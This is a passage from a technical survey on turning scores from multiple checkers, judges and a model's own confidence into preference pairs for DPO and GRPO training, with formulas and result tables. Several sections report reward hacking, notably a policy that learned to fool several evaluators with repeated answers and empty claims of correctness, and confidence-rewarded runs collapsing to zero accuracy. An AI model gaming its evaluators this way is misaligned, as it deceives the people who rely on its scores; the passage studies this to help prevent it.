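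*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) explains this result mathematically. Suppose a developer draws *n* reward models at random from those a training procedure could produce, and trains a policy on their average score. As *n* grows, the difference in true quality between this policy and one trained on the procedure's expected score shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. A larger ensemble therefore brings the policy closer to the best possible result if the expected score equals true quality, but if the procedure has a systematic bias, adding models brings the policy closer to the one that bias favours.

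Training can also magnify a small bias. Under the penalized objective behind DPO, the best policy scales each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, so a given bias has a larger effect when the penalty β is weaker. If all the checkers overrate a style by 0.5 points, the probability of an answer in that style, relative to an equally good answer without it, grows by a factor of 1.6 with β = 1 and 148 with β = 0.1.

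Picking the highest-scoring of several candidates exploits errors even without training, because the winner is often an answer that the checkers overrated. Afrin and Shihab show that, if large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution, the winner's average score overstates its quality by at most

$$\sqrt{2\,v \ln K}$$

plus any constant offset for the prompt. Here *K* is the number of candidates and *v* is the variance of the checkers' averaged error. If each judge's error has a standard deviation of 1 and there are 32 candidates, the limit is 0.88 for nine independent judges and 1.78 for nine judges worth 2.18 votes. More candidates raise the limit slowly, but more judges of the same kind hardly lower it.

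In a recent experiment, a policy exploited several evaluators at once. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems without using the correct answers. An evaluator read each solution and answered "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the log of the probability it gave to "Yes". At first this worked almost as well as training on the true answers, and accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90 percent.

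With much longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell sharply. The policy had learned to repeat its final answer many times and to add empty claims such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the policy itself and three other models from different developers. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy collapsed in the same way. The policy found phrases that led most of the evaluators to accept wrong solutions. The evaluators were small models, so stronger judges might take longer to fool, though Kohli's much larger judges also shared many errors.

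Showing the evaluator the correct answer on a small share of problems worked better than adding evaluators. In runs where the policy was its own evaluator, accuracy stayed stable when 10 percent of the evaluation prompts included the correct answer and dropped only slightly when 1 percent did. So few may have been enough partly because the reward falls much more when the evaluator detects an error than it rises when a phrase is persuasive. A persuasive phrase that raises the probability of "Yes" from 90 to 99 percent increases the reward by 0.1, but if the evaluator detects the error and the probability falls to 1 percent, the reward drops by 4.5.

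## Turning combined scores into preference pairs

A quality measure ranks the candidates for a prompt, but DPO trains on pairs. Four candidates form six possible pairs and 200 form 19,900, so the developer needs a rule for choosing which pairs to train on. The table applies five common rules to the four programs. The first four rules use the sum of standard scores, which ranks the programs B (2.88), C (0.69), D (−1.25) and A (−2.32). The fifth rule uses only the unit tests.

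At the start of DPO training, every pair pushes the probability of its preferred program up and that of its rejected program down with equal strength. The net push on a program is therefore the number of pairs that prefer it minus the number that reject it.

| Rule | Pairs | Net push on B, C, D, A | What the rule throws away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | B over A | 1, 0, 0, −1 | Everything about C and D |
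| All pairs | All six | 3, 1, −1, −3 | Only the size of each gap |
| One random pair | Any of the six | 0.5, 0.17, −0.17, −0.5 on average | The other five pairs |
| Margin of at least 2.5 | B over A, B over D, C over A | 2, 1, −1, −2 | Close comparisons |
| Correct against incorrect | A and D over B and C | −2, −2, 2, 2 | Differences among correct programs and among incorrect ones |

Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest is simple and gives the widest contrast. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* describes using this rule after sampling four answers per prompt and scoring them with a judge. The policy learns what separates its best answers from its worst, but little about what separates a good answer from an excellent one. The rule also relies heavily on the top-scoring candidate, which the checkers may have overrated.

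Using all pairs teaches the policy the whole ranking, but a mid-ranked candidate is preferred in some pairs and rejected in others, which cancels much of the push on it. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that only 2/K of the pairs from K candidates include the best one, which is half for four candidates and a tenth for twenty. It recommends pairing the best candidate with each of the others. For the four programs, this gives net pushes of 3, −1, −1 and −1. Because the top candidate is in every pair, every label for that prompt could be wrong if the checkers overrated it. Random pairs teach the same ranking as all pairs on average, with fewer pairs and more noise.

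A minimum margin removes pairs whose order may be due to noise in the scores. It also removes fine distinctions and drops prompts whose candidates are all about equally good.

Pairing correct answers with incorrect ones teaches only the difference between passing and failing. The sum of standard scores would reverse the labels on all four such pairs in the table. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) used this rule on reasoning problems, with correctness decided by the final answer, and added a loss term that raises the likelihood of the preferred answer. The rule yields no pairs when the candidates all pass or all fail, which happens 66 percent of the time with four attempts at a problem that the policy solves 90 percent of the time.

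The pairs also change as the policy improves. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) used DPO to train a model on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, where an answer had to be both correct and in a box to succeed. The share of answers with the right format rose from 42 to 98 percent, while full success rose from 30 to 65 percent. By then, 96 percent of the failures had the right format, so a format check could identify the better answer in very few pairs.

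The format checker still recognized unboxed answers almost perfectly, but the probability that it scored a successful answer above a failed one fell from 0.92 to 0.51, close to chance. A developer might wrongly conclude from this drop that the checker had stopped working. Cieślak and Łubiński recommend testing each checker on the failures it is meant to catch and keeping some of those failures in the data.

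### Comparing the rules in training

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, compared pairs from different parts of the ranking. They sampled 200 answers per prompt from each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and scored them with ArmoRM. For each prompt they picked seven answers: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. For each model they trained one policy on each of the 21 possible pairings, 84 policies in all, and measured how often a judge preferred each policy's answers on AlpacaEval 2, correcting for length.

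They then repeated some of the runs on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 answers per prompt:

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 5 | Worst of 5 | 45.2% |
| Best of 400 | Worst of 400 | 42.0% |
| Best of 400 | Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% |
| Best of 400 | At the mean | 48.2% |
| Best of 400 | Two standard deviations above the mean | 28.4% |
| Two standard deviations above the mean | Two standard deviations below the mean | 50.7% |

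Pairing the best answer with the worst therefore worked less well with 400 candidates than with five. Training on pairs of two high-scoring answers gave the worst results, though still better than the untrained model's 23.8 percent. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the rejected answer should score two standard deviations below the mean, but their figures support a looser rule. Rejecting an answer that scored at the mean did only 0.9 points worse, a difference that could be chance on a test of 805 questions.

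They attribute the decline to overfitting, because the best-against-worst runs had the lowest training loss. They also argue that the widening gap between the highest and lowest scores saturates the loss. This argument is incomplete, because the DPO loss contains the policy's probabilities, not the reward model's scores. Another possible explanation is that the worst of 400 answers is so unusual that the policy learns little of use by avoiding it.

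Their final recipe pairs the highest-scoring of all the candidates, as the preferred response, with the lowest-scoring of five random ones, as the rejected response. With this rule, generating more candidates generally improved the policy, up to 100 or 200 per prompt. If scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, which is another sign that the rejected response's exact position in the distribution matters little.

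*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested fixed margins. A judge scored answers from 0 to 9, and each run trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 30,000 pairs. Margins of 2 or 3 gave the best average over six benchmarks, 1.29 points above margins of 1 and 5.42 points above margins of 4 or more. The poor result for large margins seems to conflict with *Finding the Sweet Spot*, where widely separated answers worked well. One likely reason is that those answers all came from the policy, while *AIR* also used answers from other models. A large margin in *AIR* may therefore mostly separate strong models' answers from weak models' answers.

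The overall level of the scores mattered more than the margin. With the mix of margins held constant, pairs whose preferred answer scored at least 8 gave results 9.35 points higher than pairs whose preferred answer scored 6 or less. Standardizing scores within each prompt removes this information, so a developer who does this still needs the original scores for filtering.

The best rule also depends on how reliable the checker is. Kalisch, Seibold and colleagues (2026), in *Region-Normalized DPO for Medical Image Segmentation under Noisy Judges*, trained a model to outline organs in chest X-rays. Their judge was another outlining model, which scored each candidate by its overlap with the judge's own outline. The weak judge had learned from three labelled images and the strong one from six. The table shows overlap with the true outlines, where 1 is perfect:

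| Judge | Pairing rule | Peak, test images | Late in training, validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Best against the model's current output | 0.599 | 0.503 |
| Weak | Best against a random lower candidate | 0.604 | 0.565 |
| Weak | Best against the first candidate below a set margin | 0.604 | 0.582 |
| Weak | Random pair | 0.608 | 0.594 |
| Strong | Best against a random lower candidate | 0.696 | 0.679 |
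| Strong | Random pair | 0.673 | 0.642 |

With a weak judge, random pairs worked best because fewer labels depended on a top candidate that the judge might have misjudged. With a strong judge, using the top candidate worked better in all four comparisons across two datasets. The advantage of random pairs was less consistent. On heart scans with a better starting model, their late score was 0.568, compared with 0.645 for top-ranked pairs. These results are for images, and language models may behave differently. In another test on images, *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) found that an image generator learned best from the pairs with the largest margins and worst from those with the smallest. Training on all pairs gave results in between.

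### When each comparison costs money

If checkers score candidates one at a time, labels for all the pairs come free. If a judge or a person has to compare answers two at a time, the developer must choose pairs before knowing which answer will win. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, prove that, with enough labels, the shortfall between a DPO-trained policy and the best possible one is at most a constant times

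$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\left(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of labelled pairs. The matrix *I* measures how strongly each change in the model's parameters would alter its answers, and Σ_D measures how much information the chosen pairs give about each change. The dagger denotes a form of matrix inverse, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The best pairs are therefore those that give the most information about the changes that most affect the model's answers, and a pair with a large margin may not do this.

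In simulations, choosing pairs this way reduced the shortfall by 4 to 44 percent compared with one earlier method and by 58 to 61 percent compared with another. Comparing the answers the model was most likely to write did poorly. The proof assumes that labelling errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so it doesn't cover errors that checkers share. Using a selection method is also not always worth the effort. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared random pairs with pairs chosen using the policy's own implied rewards, at equal labelling budgets, and found the random pairs hard to beat.

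### Combining scores or counting votes

A developer can also let each checker vote on each pair instead of combining the scores first. Among the four programs, B beats A by three votes to one and beats C and D by two to one. C beats A by three to one and D by two to one, and A beats D by two to one. The resulting order is B, C, A, D. The sum of standard scores put D above A, but votes, like ranks, ignore the size of each difference, so A's linter failure counts no more than any other loss.

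A stricter rule keeps a pair only if no checker disagrees. It yields no pairs here, because none of the four programs is at least as good as another on every check. Unanimity works better when all the checkers measure the same thing. If four independent checkers each pick the better answer 80 percent of the time, they all agree on 41 percent of pairs, and 99.6 percent of those labels are right. Unanimous labels are less reliable when the checkers share errors, as with Kohli's nine judges.

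Majority votes can also contradict one another. Suppose three checkers score three candidates like this:

| Candidate | Checker 1 | Checker 2 | Checker 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Y | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Z | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

Checkers 1 and 3 rank X above Y, checkers 1 and 2 rank Y above Z, and checkers 2 and 3 rank Z above X. The majority therefore ranks X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X, so no candidate is best. This is the Condorcet paradox from the theory of elections. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) notes that no reward model can represent such rankings, because a reward model gives each candidate a single number, and numbers cannot be ordered in a cycle.

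When three preference pairs form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), training on all of them with DPO doesn't teach the model which answer is best. The loss for each pair depends on the difference between the two answers' log-ratios, and these differences add up to zero around the cycle. The average loss is lowest when every difference is zero, as it is when training starts.

The sum ranks the candidates Y, X, Z, which avoids the cycle. Y ranks above X because its lead of 0.7 on checker 2 outweighs its deficit of 0.1 on each of the other two. If the developer reduced checker 2's weight from 1 to 0.2, X would come first. A single quality measure never produces cycles because it fixes in advance how much of one quality makes up for a lack of another, so the quality of the ranking depends on those trade-offs.

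When a single judge's verdicts form a cycle, an error is a more likely cause. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) has a judge compare every pair of candidates and leaves out ties. Its analysis shows that verdicts appearing in many cycles are more likely to be wrong, so the method looks for a set of verdicts that has no cycles and leaves out the suspect ones. Finding the largest such set exactly is computationally hard for large groups of candidates. The method would be less suitable for X, Y and Z, because the three checkers may all be right, and removing a result to break the cycle would make a trade-off that the developer hadn't chosen.

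### Ties

Ties are common when judges use coarse scales. *DPL* (Nath, Volozin and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 rated the two answers equally in about 17 percent of UltraFeedback pairs. If a developer labelled those pairs at random and one answer in each was really better, about 8.5 percent of the dataset's labels would be wrong. If the answers were equally good, DPO would still train the model to favour one of them.

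The simplest way to handle ties is to drop tied pairs. When several candidates tie for the highest or lowest score, LLM-jp-4's developers pick one of the highest at random and pair it with up to two of the lowest. Choosing at random is harmless if tied answers are interchangeable, since the two answers in each pair still differ in score.

A finer scale reduces ties but may not produce better labels, because some of the new differences between answers may be noise. He and colleagues tested two ways of getting finer scores from a judge. Averaging five runs gave results 1.9 points worse than one run with no randomness, and weighting each possible grade by its probability gave results 1.4 points worse.

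A tied pair can still show whether both answers are good or both are bad, so Nath and colleagues turn off the comparison for ties and use this information instead. If both answers score at least 7 out of 10, training only raises the likelihood of the one listed as preferred. If both score below 4, training only lowers the likelihood of the one listed as rejected.

### When length or style predicts the label

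The preference pairs used in DPO don't include the reason one answer is better. If the preferred answer is longer in most pairs, training can lower the loss by making the policy write longer answers, even if the checkers scored the preferred answers higher for accuracy. The same can happen with bullet points, a confident tone, or the style of a particular model.

He and colleagues tested this with answers from two sources: the model they were training and a pool of other models. When either source could supply the preferred answer, the trained model averaged 29.4 on three benchmarks. When the preferred answer always came from the model itself, the average fell to 23.4. When it always came from the other models, the average was 15.9, slightly below the model's 16.9 before training. He and colleagues suggest that the model learned to recognize an answer's source instead of its quality. When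 the other models always supplied the preferred answer, training also constantly lowered the likelihood of the model's own answers, which may have reduced its scores further.

To limit the effect of length, the LLM-jp-4 developers discard pairs in which one answer has more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. This removes the most extreme cases, but the preferred answer could still be 1.4 times as long in every remaining pair. A developer can check for this by counting how often the longer answer wins, then balance the pairs so that length no longer predicts the label. Balancing has a drawback too, because some short answers lose for a good reason, such as leaving out half of what the user asked for.

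### Wrong answers that look right

Pairs in which the rejected answer is obviously bad may teach the policy little. Lu, Zhu and Yu (2025), in *Hard Negative Sample—Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, looked for mathematical solutions that a model presents confidently but that contain a serious flaw. They wanted to find these "hard negatives" without paying for a large judge, so they combined small models and programs into a checker that compares each solution with a reference solution. It measures six kinds of error:

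- steps whose content differs from the reference
- missing or unnecessary steps
- steps in the wrong order
- steps that contradict one another or don't follow
- wrong formulas, which count for more than slips in arithmetic
- a wrong final answer

One weighted sum of these scores measures overall wrongness. Another, called absurdity, leaves out the last two scores and so measures how unsound the reasoning is. A solution qualifies as a hard negative if the model is confident in it, it is close to a good solution, and it scores fairly high on wrongness and on either absurdity or a particular reasoning error. The checker takes about 0.6 seconds per solution on an ordinary processor. It reduced a pool of about 600,000 solutions to roughly 10,000 pairs.

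Lu and colleagues tested the method on three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Random pairs of correct and incorrect solutions raised accuracy on GSM8K by 0.6 to 0.8 points but lowered it on the harder MATH benchmark by 0.8 to 1.1. Pairs with hard negatives raised accuracy on GSM8K by 2.3 to 3.8 points and on MATH by 1.5 to 1.9.

The comparison doesn't show that hard negatives caused the whole improvement, because the runs that used them also gave some pairs more weight than others. The selection favours solutions in which the model is confident, but the weights favour those in which it is less confident. A third run with hard negatives and equal weights would have separated the effects.

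### Labels with a recorded derivation

A judge's verdict on a pair doesn't show which feature of the prompt or answer decided it. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, built a labeler that stores every step for pairs about when a model should refuse a request:

1. A language model fills in ten attributes. Six describe the prompt, such as its topic and whether it asks for step-by-step instructions. Four describe the answer, such as whether it refuses.
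2. Eight written rules turn the attributes into a verdict on each answer. For example, refusing to explain how to do something on a sensitive topic is a justified refusal.
3. A fixed ranking orders the verdicts: helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal, harmful compliance.
4. The answer with the higher verdict becomes the preferred one. If the verdicts are equal or no rule applies to one of the answers, the pair gets no label.

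Of 481 starting pairs, 465 remained after removing 11 with equal verdicts and five that included an answer no rule covered. Anyone with the stored attributes can recompute these labels without running the language model again. A program confirmed that no combination of attributes triggers two rules with different verdicts.

The records show how a label was produced, but the attributes can still be wrong. The language model agreed with a panel of six people 76 percent of the time on whether a prompt asked for actionable steps. In all 43 disagreements, the model marked the prompt as asking for them and the panel did not. Such an error can cause an unjustified refusal to be counted as justified. When Lyu and Rahmani replaced the model's prompt attributes with those from another model, Mistral-Large, 40 of the 465 labels reversed and 29 disappeared.

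The stored attributes also showed a fault in an earlier version, which read the prompt again with each answer. In 291 of the 481 pairs, it gave the same prompt different attributes depending on the answer. The new version reads each prompt once, without an answer, and uses the same attributes for both answers.

Lyu and Rahmani then compared the labeler with the same language model acting as a judge. They used the 443 pairs for which both methods gave a label, and the two methods disagreed on 93 of them. For each set of labels, they trained a 12-billion-parameter model with DPO five times. They measured how often the trained models refused 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 655 toxic prompts:

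| Source of labels | Refused harmless prompts | Refused toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.2% | 86.1% |
| Judge | 45.6% | 84.8% |
| Rules, prompt read separately with each answer | 44.6% | 85.1% |
| Rules, one shared reading of the prompt | 40.5% | 85.0% |

With the new labeler, the refusal rate on harmless prompts was 5.1 points lower than with the judge, and there was no detectable difference on toxic prompts. Most of that gain came with the shared reading, since the rules with separate readings beat the judge by only 1.0 point. A developer might therefore improve an ordinary judge by having it interpret the prompt once before showing it any answers, although this experiment did not test that.

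The rule-based labeler selected the pairs, which may have given it an advantage. A program counted refusals by looking for set phrases near the start of each answer, so the results don't show whether the additional answers were helpful or safe.

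## The trained model's own confidence as a quality signal

The checkers described so far read a finished answer and score it. A developer can also take a score from the policy itself. The policy writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each position it computes a probability for every possible next token. High probabilities mean that the policy is confident. If its confident answers tend to be right, this confidence can rank candidates without another model or any trusted labels. But it isn't independent evidence, because whatever caused the policy to make a mistake may also make it confident in that mistake.

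### Measures of confidence

In the formulas below, an answer *y* has *T* tokens, y_t is the token at position *t*, and p_t(v) is the policy's probability for token *v* at that position.

Sequence probability is the chance of writing the whole answer:

$$P(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t(y_t)$$

Scoring an answer by the probability the model assigns to the whole text favors short answers, because every extra token multiplies the score by a number below 1. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 50-token answer scores about 190 times as high as a 100-token answer. Averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities removes this advantage but rewards padding. Once a phrase has appeared several times, the model can predict the next repetition almost perfectly, so repeating it raises the average.

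Token entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

$$H(y) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\sum_{v} p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

Entropy is zero when the model gives one token all the probability, so developers reward low entropy as a sign of confidence. Repetition makes the next token easier to predict, which lowers entropy and raises the average log probability.

Self-certainty measures how far the policy's probabilities are from a uniform distribution over all *N* tokens in its vocabulary:

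$$C(y) = -\frac{1}{TN}\sum_{t}\sum_{v} \log\big(N\,p_t(v)\big)$$

Self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so the thousands of tokens that the policy would never generate can outweigh the few that it might. In a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.9 for one token and 0.033 for each of the others give a self-certainty of 1.19. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.098, 0.001 and 0.001 give 2.67, although the top token is no more likely and the second is about three times as likely as in the first case.

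The gap between the top two tokens ignores the rest of the vocabulary. Developers usually average it over only the *M* tokens of the final answer:

$$D(y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{answer}} \big(p_t^{(1)} - p_t^{(2)}\big)$$

In the four-token example, the gap falls from 0.87 to 0.80 while self-certainty more than doubles, so the two measures rank the two distributions' confidence in opposite order. The gap can also be wide after bad reasoning, because once the working has reached a wrong total, the policy only has to copy it.

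The last measure compares several answers. The policy answers the same prompt *k* times, and each answer's score is the share of samples that reach the same final result:

$$S(y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\big[a_i = a(y)\big]$$

Here a(y) is the final result of answer *y*, and the bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The measure relies on correct answers sharing a result while wrong answers differ from one another. It can fail when many samples share a misunderstanding and so agree on the same wrong result. Chance agreement is also more likely when there are few possible results, as in a multiple-choice question. The measure needs a final result that a program can extract and compare, so it suits mathematics better than essays.

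A developer can use any of these measures to rank the answers to one prompt, preferring those in which the model is more confident. The developer can also use the measure directly as a reward in GRPO.

### Preference pairs from votes

Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, used agreement between samples to build pairs for DPO. For each mathematics problem, the policy wrote eight solutions. The preferred solution had the most common answer and the rejected one had the least common. In the first round, they dropped problems on which fewer than half of the solutions agreed. Each remaining pair received a label weight:

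$$w = \frac{V^+ - V^-}{k}$$

V⁺ and V⁻ are the numbers of votes for the preferred and rejected answers. If five of eight solutions give 42, two give 36 and one gives 40, a solution ending in 42 is preferred to the one ending in 40, with a weight of (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5. The loss is the usual DPO loss plus a term that raises the likelihood of the preferred solution, and the weight multiplies both parts.

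Prasad and colleagues ran two rounds of training on Llama-3 8B, using new problems written by a language model as well as existing ones. The table shows accuracy when the model writes a single answer:

| Source of labels | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.2% | 14.5% |
| ArmoRM reward model | 50.1% | 18.1% |
| Votes | 63.9% | 19.7% |
| True answers | 64.3% | 20.3% |

Votes did almost as well as true answers because vote share correlated strongly with accuracy, at about 0.8 across the datasets. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, two rounds of training with votes raised accuracy from 11.6 to 18.1 percent, while one round with ArmoRM lowered it slightly. The training used the test puzzles but not their solutions.

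The weight helped modestly. Setting it to 1 for every pair lowered single-answer accuracy by 1.3 to 2.5 points on GSM8K and by 1.0 to 1.4 on MATH. With majority voting, the unweighted model scored a point higher after two rounds on MATH, although Prasad and colleagues describe the weighted loss as better in all cases.

The threshold for the required vote share mattered more. On MATH, raising it from 10 to 50 percent cut the training set from 6,700 pairs to 1,800 but raised the trained model's accuracy from 15.4 to 17.4 percent. A threshold of 70 percent gave the cleanest labels but left only about 700 pairs, and accuracy fell to 14.8 percent.

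Each round also made the policy's answers more alike. Prasad and colleagues had to draw eight more solutions per problem, with more randomness, to find one they could reject. Some of this agreement came from higher accuracy, but training on votes also increases agreement whether or not the common answer is right.

### Preference pairs from token gaps

van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, ranked answers by the gap between the top two tokens. Their policy wrote ten answers to each question, one starting with each of its ten most likely first tokens, and then always continued with the most likely next token. They measured the gap over the final result only. The rankings served either to fit a reward model for reinforcement learning or as preference pairs for DPO.

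| Model | Training | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 79.4% | 53.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Reward model | 78.1% | 58.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | DPO | 71.6% | 50.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 98.1% | 85.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Reward model | 98.8% | 88.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | DPO | 96.1% | 84.7% |

The reward-model version improved three of the four results on these arithmetic tests, and DPO lowered all four. This may be because a reward model fitted to many rankings smooths out individual errors, while DPO trains on each pair as given. The untrained Qwen model could already reach 58.5 percent on GSM8K by writing ten answers and choosing the one with the widest gap, so training mostly let it reach the same accuracy by writing one answer instead of ten.

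Van Niekerk and colleagues also wanted to improve the policy's calibration. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, training with the reward model reduced the average difference between Gemma's confidence and accuracy from 16.1 to 5.1 points, while DPO raised it to 18.8. On GSM8K, training with the reward model left the difference almost unchanged for both Gemma and Qwen. Qwen's was still 41.9 points, so its confidence was a poor guide to how likely an answer was to be right, though it could still rank answers usefully.

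### Requiring confidence throughout an answer

The Intuitor method uses an answer's average self-certainty as its only reward. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe an Intuitor run on Qwen3-1.7B in which average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 between steps 30 and 80, while accuracy on MATH fell from 73.4 percent to zero. In one late response, the model repeatedly listed and rechecked the divisors of a number but kept leaving out 142, although it had already worked out that 284/2 = 142.

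An average can be high when some parts of an answer are very uncertain. Selective Internal Feedback (SIF), the method that Lu and colleagues propose, therefore compares answers at several levels of certainty:

1. Sort each answer's tokens from most to least certain, and average the self-certainty in ten windows spread along that ranking.
2. Compare answers to the same prompt in pairs. An answer beats another if it has the higher average in at least eight of the ten windows.
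3. Give a reward of 1 to an answer that beats at least three quarters of the others, and 0 to the rest.
4. Leave out answers that are too short to compare, and skip prompts whose answers all get the same reward.

The table shows average accuracy over twelve mathematics and science benchmarks. TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning) rewards answers that match the majority. SIF's figures come from the end of training, while the other trained models' come from their best checkpoint on a labelled validation set.

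| Training signal | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 24.0% | 39.2% |
| Average self-certainty (Intuitor) | 24.9% | 34.5% | 43.5% |
| Majority answer (TTRL) | 27.1% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| SIF | 26.2% | 39.2% | 45.3% |
| True answers | 27.6% | 36.1% | 43.8% |

SIF beat training on true answers for both Qwen models. Its rewards can't contain better information about correctness than the true answers, so at least part of the gain must come from something else. SIF also selected only weakly for correctness, as the answers it kept were just 2 to 5 points more accurate than the full batch. Excluding short answers explains little of the benefit, since Intuitor with the same length limit still did clearly worse than SIF.

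In that comparison, SIF's accuracy fell by only 0.7 points from its peak to the end of training, while Intuitor's fell by 7.0. With a simpler rule that rewarded the two most self-certain answers in each group, accuracy peaked at 75.9 percent and then collapsed to 6.1 percent. This is good evidence that Lu and colleagues' rule slows the decline in runs of this length, but it doesn't establish whether the rule would prevent a collapse over a much longer run.

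### Mixing own confidence with outside scores

A developer who has a judge or an exact check can treat the policy's confidence as one more score. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Rationale-Answer Alignment of LVLMs via Self-Rationale Calibration*, did this for models that answer questions about images. The policy wrote up to six candidates, each with an explanation and an answer. A judge that could see the true answer compared every two candidates in both orders, and its verdicts added up to a winning score *w* for each candidate. The policy's probability of writing a candidate gave a second score, *p*. The two scores have very different scales, so Wu and colleagues converted both to ranks before combining them:

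$$\tilde{w}_i = \alpha R(w_i) + (1-\alpha) R(p_i)$$

The candidate with the highest combined score became the preferred answer for DPO, and the one with the lowest became the rejected answer. As printed, the rank formula gives the best candidate the lowest value, which would reverse every label, so *R* presumably gives the best candidate the highest value instead.

The weight α determines when the policy's ranking can override the judge's. Suppose four candidates have ranks from 0.25 for the worst to 1 for the best. The judge ranks A first and B second, while the policy ranks B first and A last. B then wins if α is below 0.75. Including the policy's ranking can break near-ties in the judge's scores, but it also favours answers that the policy would probably have written anyway.

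The full method raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on the MMStar benchmark from 32.1 to 38.9, while six other alignment methods reached at most 33.7. Wu and colleagues also trained the policy on explanations from a much larger model and showed the judge the true answers, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of confidence alone.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ICPO*, used the policy's probabilities in the opposite direction. Their method adds a bonus to a reward from an outside check, and the bonus tends to favour answers that the policy considers unlikely. If p_k is the average token probability of answer *k*, and p_G is that of the most likely answer in the group, the bonus is

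$$S_k = \delta \sum_{j:\,p_j > p_k} \frac{\log p_j}{\log p_k} - \delta \log p_G$$

where δ is a scaling constant. The last term is the same for every answer in the group, so it mostly cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. With δ = 1 and average probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the first term is 0.67, 0.30 and 0. If the least likely answer has a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.5, its first term drops to 0.10, so near-gibberish earns little.

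A cap ties the bonus to the outside reward R:

$$R_{\text{final}} = R + \omega \min\left(S_k, \frac{|R|}{\tau}\right)$$

Correctness makes up 90 percent of R and formatting 10 percent, so a wrong answer in the right format can receive at most a tenth of the largest bonus available to a right answer. The weight ω rises over the first 40 percent of training and then declines, because by then the policy has learned most of the good but unlikely answers and the rest may be noise.

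Compared with ordinary GRPO, *ICPO* raised Llama-3.1-8B's average from 44.4 to 47.1 percent on four general benchmarks and from 30.6 to 33.0 percent on three mathematics benchmarks. Gemma-2-2B's general average rose from 32.4 to 33.8 percent, but its mathematics average stayed at 15.8 percent. When an outside check can confirm that an answer is right, the policy still has something to learn from that answer if it gave it a low probability, whereas rewarding high probability mostly reinforces what the policy already does.

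### How majority rewards feed on themselves

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) argues that all rewards based on the policy's own confidence have the same basic effect of sharpening the policy's existing preferences. This is easiest to show when the reward is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for every other answer.

With the e^(r/β) scaling from DPO's penalized objective, solutions that reach the majority answer grow by a factor of e^(1/β) before normalizing, and all others have a factor of 1. If the majority answer starts with a total probability of *p*, its new probability is

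$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

Dividing by 1 − *p*′ removes the denominator:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The odds of the majority answer therefore grow by a factor of e^(1/β) with each step, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose β is 1, and a wrong answer has a probability of 40 percent while the right one has 35 percent. After one step that reaches the optimum, the wrong answer has 64 percent and the right one has 21 percent. After five such steps, they have 99 percent and 0.6 percent.

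This growth compounds because each step starts from the current policy and measures the penalty from there. If the penalty always measured distance from the original model, the odds of a fixed majority answer could grow by a factor of at most e^(1/β) in total. That limit has little effect when β is small, since it is e^200 at β = 0.005, a value that He and colleagues tested.

Their convergence theorem covers repeated training on one problem. At each iteration the policy writes several answers, the most common one earns the reward, and the policy makes one update. The theorem assumes that

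- the majority answer never changes, which is plausible if the policy draws many samples each time
- every update raises that answer's probability, and the proof also requires each update to cover at least a fixed fraction η of the distance to that step's optimum.

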